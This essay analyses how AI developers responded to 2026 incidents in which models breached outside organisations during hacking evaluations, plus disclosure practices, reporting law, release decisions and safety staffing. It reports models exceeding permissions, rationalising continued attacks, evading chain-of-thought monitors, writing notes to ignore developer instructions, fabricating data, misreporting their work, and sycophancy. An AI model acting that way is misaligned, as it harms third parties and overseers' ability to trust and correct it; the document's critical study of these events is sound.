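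But competition is a poor excuse for these mistakes. The experimental model was never meant for release, so pausing its tests on 27 June would not in itself have delayed a product. Telling the leaders of the July response what on-call staff had learned eight days earlier would have taken almost no effort. Extending an existing monitor to a hacking test would have used some computing power that OpenAI could easily spare. An executive who received the two employees' emails under the same deadline could have agreed to the monitoring and kept the launch date.

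## How Anthropic, Google and Meta handled breaches by their own models

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests for similar cases. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during testing, and OpenAI announced more cases of its own. Many of the breaches happened in tests built by one supplier, Irregular, which developers pay to measure how well their models can hack. The breaches are unusually useful for comparing developers because the leaders of all four companies learned of much the same problem at about the same time.

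### The same fault at four developers

Irregular's exercises asked models to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. A misconfiguration left the network connected to the internet, and some models attacked real organisations. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue and that it notified the developers in late July.

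Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a slightly different order of events. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified three breaches the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Both accounts can be right if Anthropic's message led Irregular to check its work for other customers.

In the table, "not public" means that the company is not known to have published the detail.

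| Question | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | One breach in January 2026, three more from April onwards | May, according to Constantin | May |
| Who noticed? | Anthropic, in its own records: three breaches in July and the fourth in August | Apparently Irregular | Irregular, which told Google in late July |
| When did the victims hear? | 27 July for the first three, though Anthropic could not reach one of them at first. It had told the fourth by September | Not public | Not public |
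| When did the public hear? | 30 July for three, September for the fourth | 5 August, when the press had the story | 18 September, when the press had the story |
| What changed? | Paused tests, automatic blocking, new rules for outside testers | An investigation. Anything further is not public | Not public |

All four developers failed to prevent the breaches for much the same reason. Each had let a supplier run powerful models without their usual safeguards, and nobody had made sure that the test network was isolated. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs live, could have exposed the fault sooner. Constantin concludes that the problem was poor management of suppliers more than four companies losing control of four models. But choosing and checking suppliers is part of a leader's job, and none of the four companies did it well enough.

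Competition can't fully explain the carelessness, because a government body with no product to launch made a similar mistake. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models with their hacking filters off and deliberately gave them internet access. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people. Willison (2026) found this entirely unsurprising given the setup. The institute said the attacks had failed and published a report about a week later.

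### Six days, about a week, and seven weeks

The developers differed much more in what they did after learning of the breaches. Anthropic disclosed its first three breaches six days after finding them. OpenAI had published its own Irregular case by 5 August.

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta confirmed its breach the same day, but only after The Information had the story. In its statement, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service "in a manner similar to" the cases at other companies. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) adds The Information's claim that the model altered the victim's internal environment. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), NPR's reporter called the statement "very brief and vague". On 7 August, US Senator Blunt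 Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns that included how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards. That concern is about Meta's management, and blaming Irregular doesn't address it.

Irregular warned Google about the breaches at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google did not publicly acknowledge them until 18 September, about seven weeks later, when The Wall Street Journal was about to report them. It told the Journal that the breaches had not warranted disclosure because its Gemini models had done no harm and had stopped each time they identified the company as real.

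Anthropic has much more to explain about its models' breaches than Google does. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Gemini retrieved no information. In Anthropic's worst case, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

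But harm is a poor test for whether to disclose a near miss. The fault in the test network was equally dangerous whether or not the model took anything, and other organisations running such tests could have learned from it. Google also assessed its own incident, using records that nobody outside the company had reviewed.

Some of Anthropic's openness also served its own interests. It markets itself as the careful developer, and OpenAI's breach the week before made it look better by comparison. Its post spelled out that comparison in a list. Still, Google could withstand the effects of disclosure better than almost any company in the world, and its founders can't lose control of it over an embarrassing news story. Pressure from investors or rivals doesn't explain the seven weeks, so they look like a choice, although it is unclear who at Google made it.

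### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour by its models. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so, by Anthropic's account, it mistook real companies for part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave that explanation in September, saying that the test environment had accidentally given the model false information.

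By then Anthropic had withdrawn much of that explanation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the records with altered evidence to see whether the models' behavior would change. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

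The replays also weaken Google's case for staying silent, which relied on three occasions when a model stopped by itself. One of Anthropic's models had done the same on realising that its target was real, and in July Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. When researchers re-ran that model from points in the same record, it usually kept attacking, so a single stop may be due to chance.

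Anthropic's new chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in tests. OpenAI's agents had written openly that they were attacking an outside company, which is much easier for a chain-of-thought monitor to detect.

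Anthropic published its July account quickly, but the account was too favorable to the company. Its decision to publish the correction weeks before selling shares to the public is better evidence about its leaders than the original post. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the breaches. OpenAI had limited METR's reviewers to less than three weeks of activity.

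Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. Outside testers must now verify before every test that the network is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor the run live. None of these rules is technically demanding, and Anthropic could have imposed most of them a year earlier.

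That spring, before any scandal forced them to, the company's leaders had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and halted most new features. By its own account, this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where the breaches were happening.

### The Cathedral intrusion

Anthropic was itself breached in October 2026. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered its business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights (the files that make up a trained model), source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating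 the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

The two accounts differ more over how serious the breach was and whether Cathedral was allowed to do it than over what happened. Cathedral benefits if the breach looks serious, while Anthropic was about to list its shares and had an interest in it looking minor. Anthropic was right that stolen weights would have been far worse. Its complaint about the rules may also be fair, since real customers' details were exposed, but it has no bearing on how easily the agents got in. It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed the intruders itself or heard about them from Cathedral, and knowing this would help more in judging its security than the argument over the rules does. This was the second time in a year that intruders had got in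 through something supplied by another company.

### OpenAI's further disclosures

Outside researchers prompted OpenAI's next disclosures. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and it promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Some of the same researchers then reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

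OpenAI released the framework on 16 September and disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Most were not break-ins. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote itself notes to ignore the developer's instructions, and that OpenAI found 27 of these notes. Another model searched for other people's leaked passwords for online services, then made up company earnings when it couldn't find the real ones. Agents also uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, or against instructions to keep their work local.

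Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee can flag a suspected case. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track, so a breach like the Hugging Face one, which outsiders most need to know about, would probably take longest. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks an incident should be public, the employee can appeal to senior leadership, but this helps only if senior leadership wants to publish.

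On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties and said its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). In October it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, and it took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

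### Why counting incidents misleads

By the autumn, OpenAI had announced far more incidents than any other developer. Its models may well have behaved worse, but it had also spent months searching its records. Developers that search harder find more incidents, an effect known as detection bias, so ranking developers by the number of incidents they announce can favor those that searched least.

Suppose two developers each run 100,000 tests.

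| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that really happened | 20 | 60 |
| Share of tests reviewed | 90% | 5% |
| Breaches found and reported | 18 | 3 |

Newspapers would report that A had six times as many breaches as B, when B had three times as many as A. If both companies publish the share they reviewed, a reader can estimate the totals by dividing the breaches found by that share, which gives 18 / 0.9 = 20 for A and 3 / 0.05 = 60 for B. The estimate for B is very rough, because finding three breaches in a 5% sample is compatible with a true total anywhere from about 12 to 175, so B might be the safer company.

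The correction also assumes that the reviewed tests are a fair sample, which Anthropic's experience calls into question. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs that it thought could have reached the internet, but its search missed a set of records containing the fourth breach. Staff came across those records only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found the same four breaches and no others as serious.

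The scan found all four known breaches, so it probably catches most serious ones, but four cases are too few to establish that it catches nearly all. A scan that missed half of all breaches would find all four one time in sixteen (0.5⁴ = 0.0625), and the people who designed this scan already knew about those four.

Google had known about three breaches since July, but until 18 September its public count was zero, the lowest of the four developers. Counts would be more useful if developers also published how many records they had searched and how they chose them, as Anthropic did. Without that information, developers are better judged by how quickly they told their victims than by how many victims they admitted to.

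### What the law required

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident count:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
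- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Bailey's claim that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the laws of California, New York and Illinois is clearly right for the first three kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth kind, which involves deception and a higher risk of catastrophe, is less clear. OpenAI itself wrote that the models had "circumvented controls" meant to isolate them. The exception for tests might not have applied either, since ExploitGym measures attacks on software, not evasion of OpenAI's own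 controls. The case would depend on whether sneaking past a barrier counts as deception and whether the breach showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Bailey is probably right about California, but a determined regulator could have argued otherwise. The Irregular breaches fit the definition less well, because the models went through a connection that people had left open.

New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for a report, but it takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have required one in July 2026. Bailey reads the Illinois law as requiring no report either.

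Europe's rules may apply more broadly. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these reports go to regulators, not the public, and that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

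A broader duty would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it. It would have mattered at Google, where a 15-day limit would have expired in mid-August. But California keeps such reports confidential, so the public might not have learned of the incident any sooner. These deadlines also start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never searches its records has no duty to report.

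None of this guarantees that the victim will be told. Data-breach laws mostly put the duty to notify on the organisation whose records leaked, which can't notify anyone until it notices the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed. A rule that developers must promptly tell the owner of any system their models enter would add little burden, and it would remove the doubt about whether Google and Meta told the companies their models had hacked.

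## Releasing or holding back a model: GPT-4o, Astra and Claude

Holding back a finished model is expensive, whereas most of the precautions that would have prevented the breaches of 2026 were cheap. A developer often has some idea from its own tests of what it would lose by holding a model back.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the model on Friday 25 April, and Altman announced that its personality had improved. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible business ideas and applauding someone who said they had stopped taking their medication.

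AI researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's review a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traced it partly to a change in training. OpenAI had started rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like being agreed with. The new reward weakened an older one that had limited sycophancy.

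Before its release, the update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that people with the new version were also more likely to come back each day. Some expert testers on staff, who tried the model by hand, told OpenAI that it felt slightly off. They mostly objected to its tone and style, and nobody formally flagged sycophancy.

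OpenAI released the update because its data showed that users liked it. In its review, OpenAI admits that this was "the wrong call". It attributes the decision to "we" and doesn't name anyone responsible.

The testers were right, but the decision to release the update was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. People who try out models by hand find something to dislike in most updates, and a company that stopped for every complaint would release very little. OpenAI's bigger mistake was not measuring sycophancy in its tests before release, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The people who noticed a problem therefore had no measurement to set against the favourable test results. Competition is a poor explanation for this omission, because writing such a test would have taken little time and lost OpenAI no customers.

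OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. On Sunday Altman admitted that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and that night staff changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been fully live for roughly four days. Withdrawing it was easy because OpenAI had the old version ready and it was clear from the complaints that the new one was bad for business.

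OpenAI ended the review with a potentially much more expensive promise to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was a tester's impression.

### A pause, then GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It is unclear who ordered the pause. Axios reported in late August that OpenAI was also delaying the release of its Astra models while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

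Anthropic paused some of its own training for several weeks that summer, so neither company can have lost much ground to the other. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two as competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing so much that they lost customers. Both were reportedly preparing to go public.

Their staff were also unusually supportive. In July, employees of frontier developers had published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, and wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours. A chief executive who pauses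 training normally has to worry about engineers leaving for a competitor, but that August hundreds of those engineers had just said publicly that slowing down might be necessary.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding as it goes along.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical in cybersecurity. It went to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT customers over the following days. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the company's most aligned model. The main evidence was a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July breach, without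 the usual safeguards, it attacked something outside its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

That is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the breach. But OpenAI designed the test after studying the breach, so a perfect score is better evidence that Astra won't repeat that mistake than that it won't make a new one.

Critics objected that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model writes down its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped to investigate the July breach, wrote the day after the release that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", whereas earlier models could solve only basic word problems that way. *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him and adds that OpenAI's own data showed some loss of monitorability, particularly for destructive actions. The broadcaster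 Rob Wiblin accused OpenAI of destroying the only meaningful assurance of safety anyone had so that it could stay competitive.

The objection is serious because only a week earlier OpenAI had made this monitoring one of its main remedies for the July breach. The July agents had written openly about what they were doing, but a model that can plan several steps without writing anything might leave a monitor much less evidence.

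Wiblin exaggerates, though. OpenAI also has detectors that inspect a model's internal activity rather than what it writes. Written reasoning was never fully reliable either, since Anthropic found that monitors reading it would have missed the company's own worst breach. OpenAI also discussed the issue openly in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. Its chapter on monitorability runs to nearly 30 pages and includes an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute and tests of whether the model can evade a monitor.

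So whoever approved the release probably knew that the model was harder to monitor and accepted it. Under OpenAI's framework, the approver was Altman or someone he had designated, and the board's safety committee could have stopped the release. According to Marcus, Brockman said that the White House had also vetted and approved the model. Marcus infers that the government isn't checking how easily models can be monitored, but it might equally have checked and not objected.

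Marcus thinks OpenAI gave up safety for relatively modest gains in performance, but the gains don't look modest. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. That makes the decision easier to explain commercially but no safer, and the loss of safety may be hard to undo, because competitors will want hidden reasoning too if it makes models better.

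### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety, gave the reasons in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety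 (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Jain explained the decision, but it is unclear whether she made it. She may have recommended it to Altman, who may have agreed at once or needed persuading. This matters for judging OpenAI's leaders because a head of safety has effective authority only if she can stop a launch herself, without relying on the chief executive to accept her advice.

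The second fault shows that a new model can lose good behaviour its predecessor had. GPT-6 Astra had done very well at staying within its permissions, but the next model lost some of that in a few weeks of further development. OpenAI learned this before the public did because it was testing for it, unlike in April 2025.

If GPT-6.1 had appeared in October, customers would have had it for between 17 and 47 days before OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In the meantime they still had GPT-6 Astra, which was 25 days old when OpenAI announced the cancellation. OpenAI lost whatever it had spent on finishing GPT-6.1, though it could presumably reuse much of that work.

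OpenAI kept GPT-6.2, the replacement for GPT-6.1, at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated the model High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes that level as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on one form of deception, a fault that had contributed to GPT-6.1's cancellation. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised customers better results on demanding tasks from fewer output tokens, so that they could do more within their usage limits. OpenAI had recovered commercially from the cancellation within two months.

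### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Anthropic's restraint that autumn took a different form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced three measures.

The most widely reported was a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

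Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch people trying to use a model for harm, were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him on this and on a decision to limit the use of one frontier model inside the company while staff strengthened its monitoring. The release pause lasts until the filters improve and has no fixed end, although some headlines gave its length as six weeks.

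The last measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build a better one.

Anthropic did not have to do any of this, since it had dropped its old pause commitment in February. It is unclear whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust had any part in the decision.

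*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduced Amodei's passage on the delay. A commenter asked how anyone could tell a real pause from a convenient one, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause. That is some protection, but the employee would have to know that the schedule had never really changed, which is hard to tell because training schedules change all the time.

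### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the measures would delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to study the waiting period, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

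| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
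| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay sets Anthropic back by much less than six weeks because the company postponed a training run but continued its research. Its staff can spend November and December improving their methods, running smaller experiments and training existing models further. The large run in January will benefit from what they have learned since November, so the resulting model should be better than one trained on the original schedule. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research.

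Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of the size of that loss. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Suppose the next model would raise that from 2.0 to 2.12 times the old pace (the second figure is made up). If Anthropic works at the lower pace for 42 days, it falls behind by

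delay = 42 × (1 − 2.0 / 2.12) = 2.4 days.

If the next model were a much bigger improvement and raised the pace to 3.0, the same formula would give a delay of 14 days. If all research had stopped, the delay would be the full 42 days. The forecasters' model is far more detailed, but the estimate of two to three days probably also depends on the next model being a modest improvement.

The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger estimated effect because it applies to every new frontier model, and each wait delays the research that leads to the next one. But researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures also assume that the wait stays in force for the whole period in which AI takes over its own development, and Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment. Lifland still considers the wait a useful rehearsal, but the Swedish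 mathematician Olle Häggström does not. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85 because the slowdown Amodei proposes is smaller than he had assumed.

Anthropic said it delayed pretraining to get better security and alignment in place first, and its staff get the full six weeks for that work. It would therefore be unfair to judge the delay by the two or three days alone. If training the model in January instead of November prevents the theft of its weights, the delay was worthwhile even if superintelligence arrives on the same day as it would have otherwise.

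Whether weeks are enough depends on how hard the problem is, which is a long-standing disagreement. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of AI developers and the societies that govern AI, and that good choices can make it very small. Lifland thinks making it that small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's position a theory of alignment through operational excellence. He accepts that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but doubts that care can make it acceptable.

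### Whether restraint had become cheap

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in 2025 but held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. In each case the new version looked better as a product, but people inside the company thought its behaviour had got worse. Altman was chief executive both times, so a change of leader can't explain the different decisions. Either OpenAI's leaders had learned to accept the drawbacks of holding back a model, or those drawbacks had become smaller.

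There is good evidence that OpenAI had learned something. In May 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face breach, it promised to block launches over bad behaviour, specifically including deception. When GPT-6.1 proved more deceptive than its predecessor, OpenAI blocked the launch as promised. By then it also had proper measurements, so the researchers who objected no longer had to rely on a feeling.

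But the cost of cancelling GPT-6.1 had also fallen. OpenAI had a three-week-old flagship on sale and a better model on the way. It was already under legal scrutiny over the breach, and another incident caused by a model acting outside its permissions would have been very expensive. Cancelling GPT-6.1 may have been the best decision on financial grounds alone.

GPT-6 Astra is the harder case. OpenAI released it during the uproar over Hugging Face, when its own tests reportedly showed that the model was harder to monitor. Public pressure had led OpenAI to delay the flagship and cancel a minor update, but not to hold the flagship back until monitoring had recovered, which might have taken months. OpenAI took the less expensive precautions and not the most expensive one. Its leaders could reply that they followed the evidence, since GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor and GPT-6.1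 behaved worse. That is a fair point, but it gives less weight to the danger of being unable to see bad behaviour than to bad behaviour itself.

Anthropic's delay at first seems to have required even less sacrifice. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The news came eleven days after a stock market listing that had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could no longer endanger the sale. Anthropic also had critics to answer. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Voters had just punished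 the industry in the midterm elections. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards, so both companies evidently expected caution to be well received.

The share price is weaker evidence than it seems, because investors may have been buying on weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One day's rise also can't measure what the company will lose if customers spend the spring using a competitor's newer model.

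Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to make restraint benefit the companies that practise it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in it. If the strategy works, cautious companies will get the best staff and competitors will copy them out of self-interest. That would be good for safety, but a company's caution would then reveal less about its leaders, because a cynical chief executive would be cautious too.

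Some of what Anthropic did was still expensive. It loses sales every week that it holds back finished models, and it had started holding them back before Amodei told the public. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. Mowshowitz seems about right that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into decisions by pressures outsiders can't see.

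Meta's breach was also public, its staff had signed the same statement, and it faced much the same public pressure as the others. Yet when Anthropic revealed at the start of September that it had paused training over the summer, Nolan counted it as only the second leading developer to do so, after OpenAI. Meta's breach was smaller than OpenAI's, which may explain some of the difference. But public pressure evidently only makes a pause easier, and the people in charge still have to choose it.

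Anthropic's next decision, in January, could be more revealing than the announcement. The press coverage will have faded by then, and OpenAI may have released a stronger model. If security still isn't good enough, Amodei will have to choose whether to start the run anyway or extend a delay that is no longer popular.

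## Safety staff: resources, departures and dismissals

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers reported bad results and their superiors acted on them. This process can work only while a developer employs enough safety researchers, gives them computing power that product teams also want, and doesn't punish them for unwelcome findings. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, where staff have left or lost their jobs more publicly than elsewhere.

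### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The pledge was smaller than it seemed. It gave the team 20% of the computing time OpenAI had already secured, to be used over four years, and excluded anything the company bought later. To take invented figures, if OpenAI had secured 100 units, the team would get 20, or five a year. If the whole company was using 200 units a year by 2025, the team's five would be 2.5% of the total.

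Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Fortune's sources were about half a dozen anonymous people who knew the team, but Leike also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, only ten months into the four years, so it could no longer argue that most of the promised computing power was still to come.

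By then both leaders had resigned. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Sutskever made no such complaint and expected OpenAI to build AGI safely. He had voted six months earlier to dismiss Altman, who still runs the company, and that alone could explain his departure.

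OpenAI moved the team's work into other research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over alignment, left in August for Anthropic, where Leike already worked. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that month, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI later closed two more teams. AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment lasted 16 months, until February 2026, according to The Next Web. But OpenAI kept hiring safety researchers during this time, so it didn't always abandon a subject when it closed a team.

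OpenAI made the promise voluntarily. After the success of ChatGPT, its products needed enormous numbers of chips, and any chief executive would have found it hard to give up a fifth of them. But the company's leaders could have said how they were measuring the 20%, or announced that they were cutting it, as Anthropic did when it openly withdrew its pause commitment.

### Exit agreements

In the same week as the resignations, Vox reported that former employees had said so little about OpenAI partly because the company had been asking people who left to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

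Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He said the equity he gave up would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Chief executives do sign papers they haven't read closely, so he may have been telling the truth, but if so, he had overlooked a rule that discouraged his former safety staff from criticising him. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms except where those terms bound both sides.

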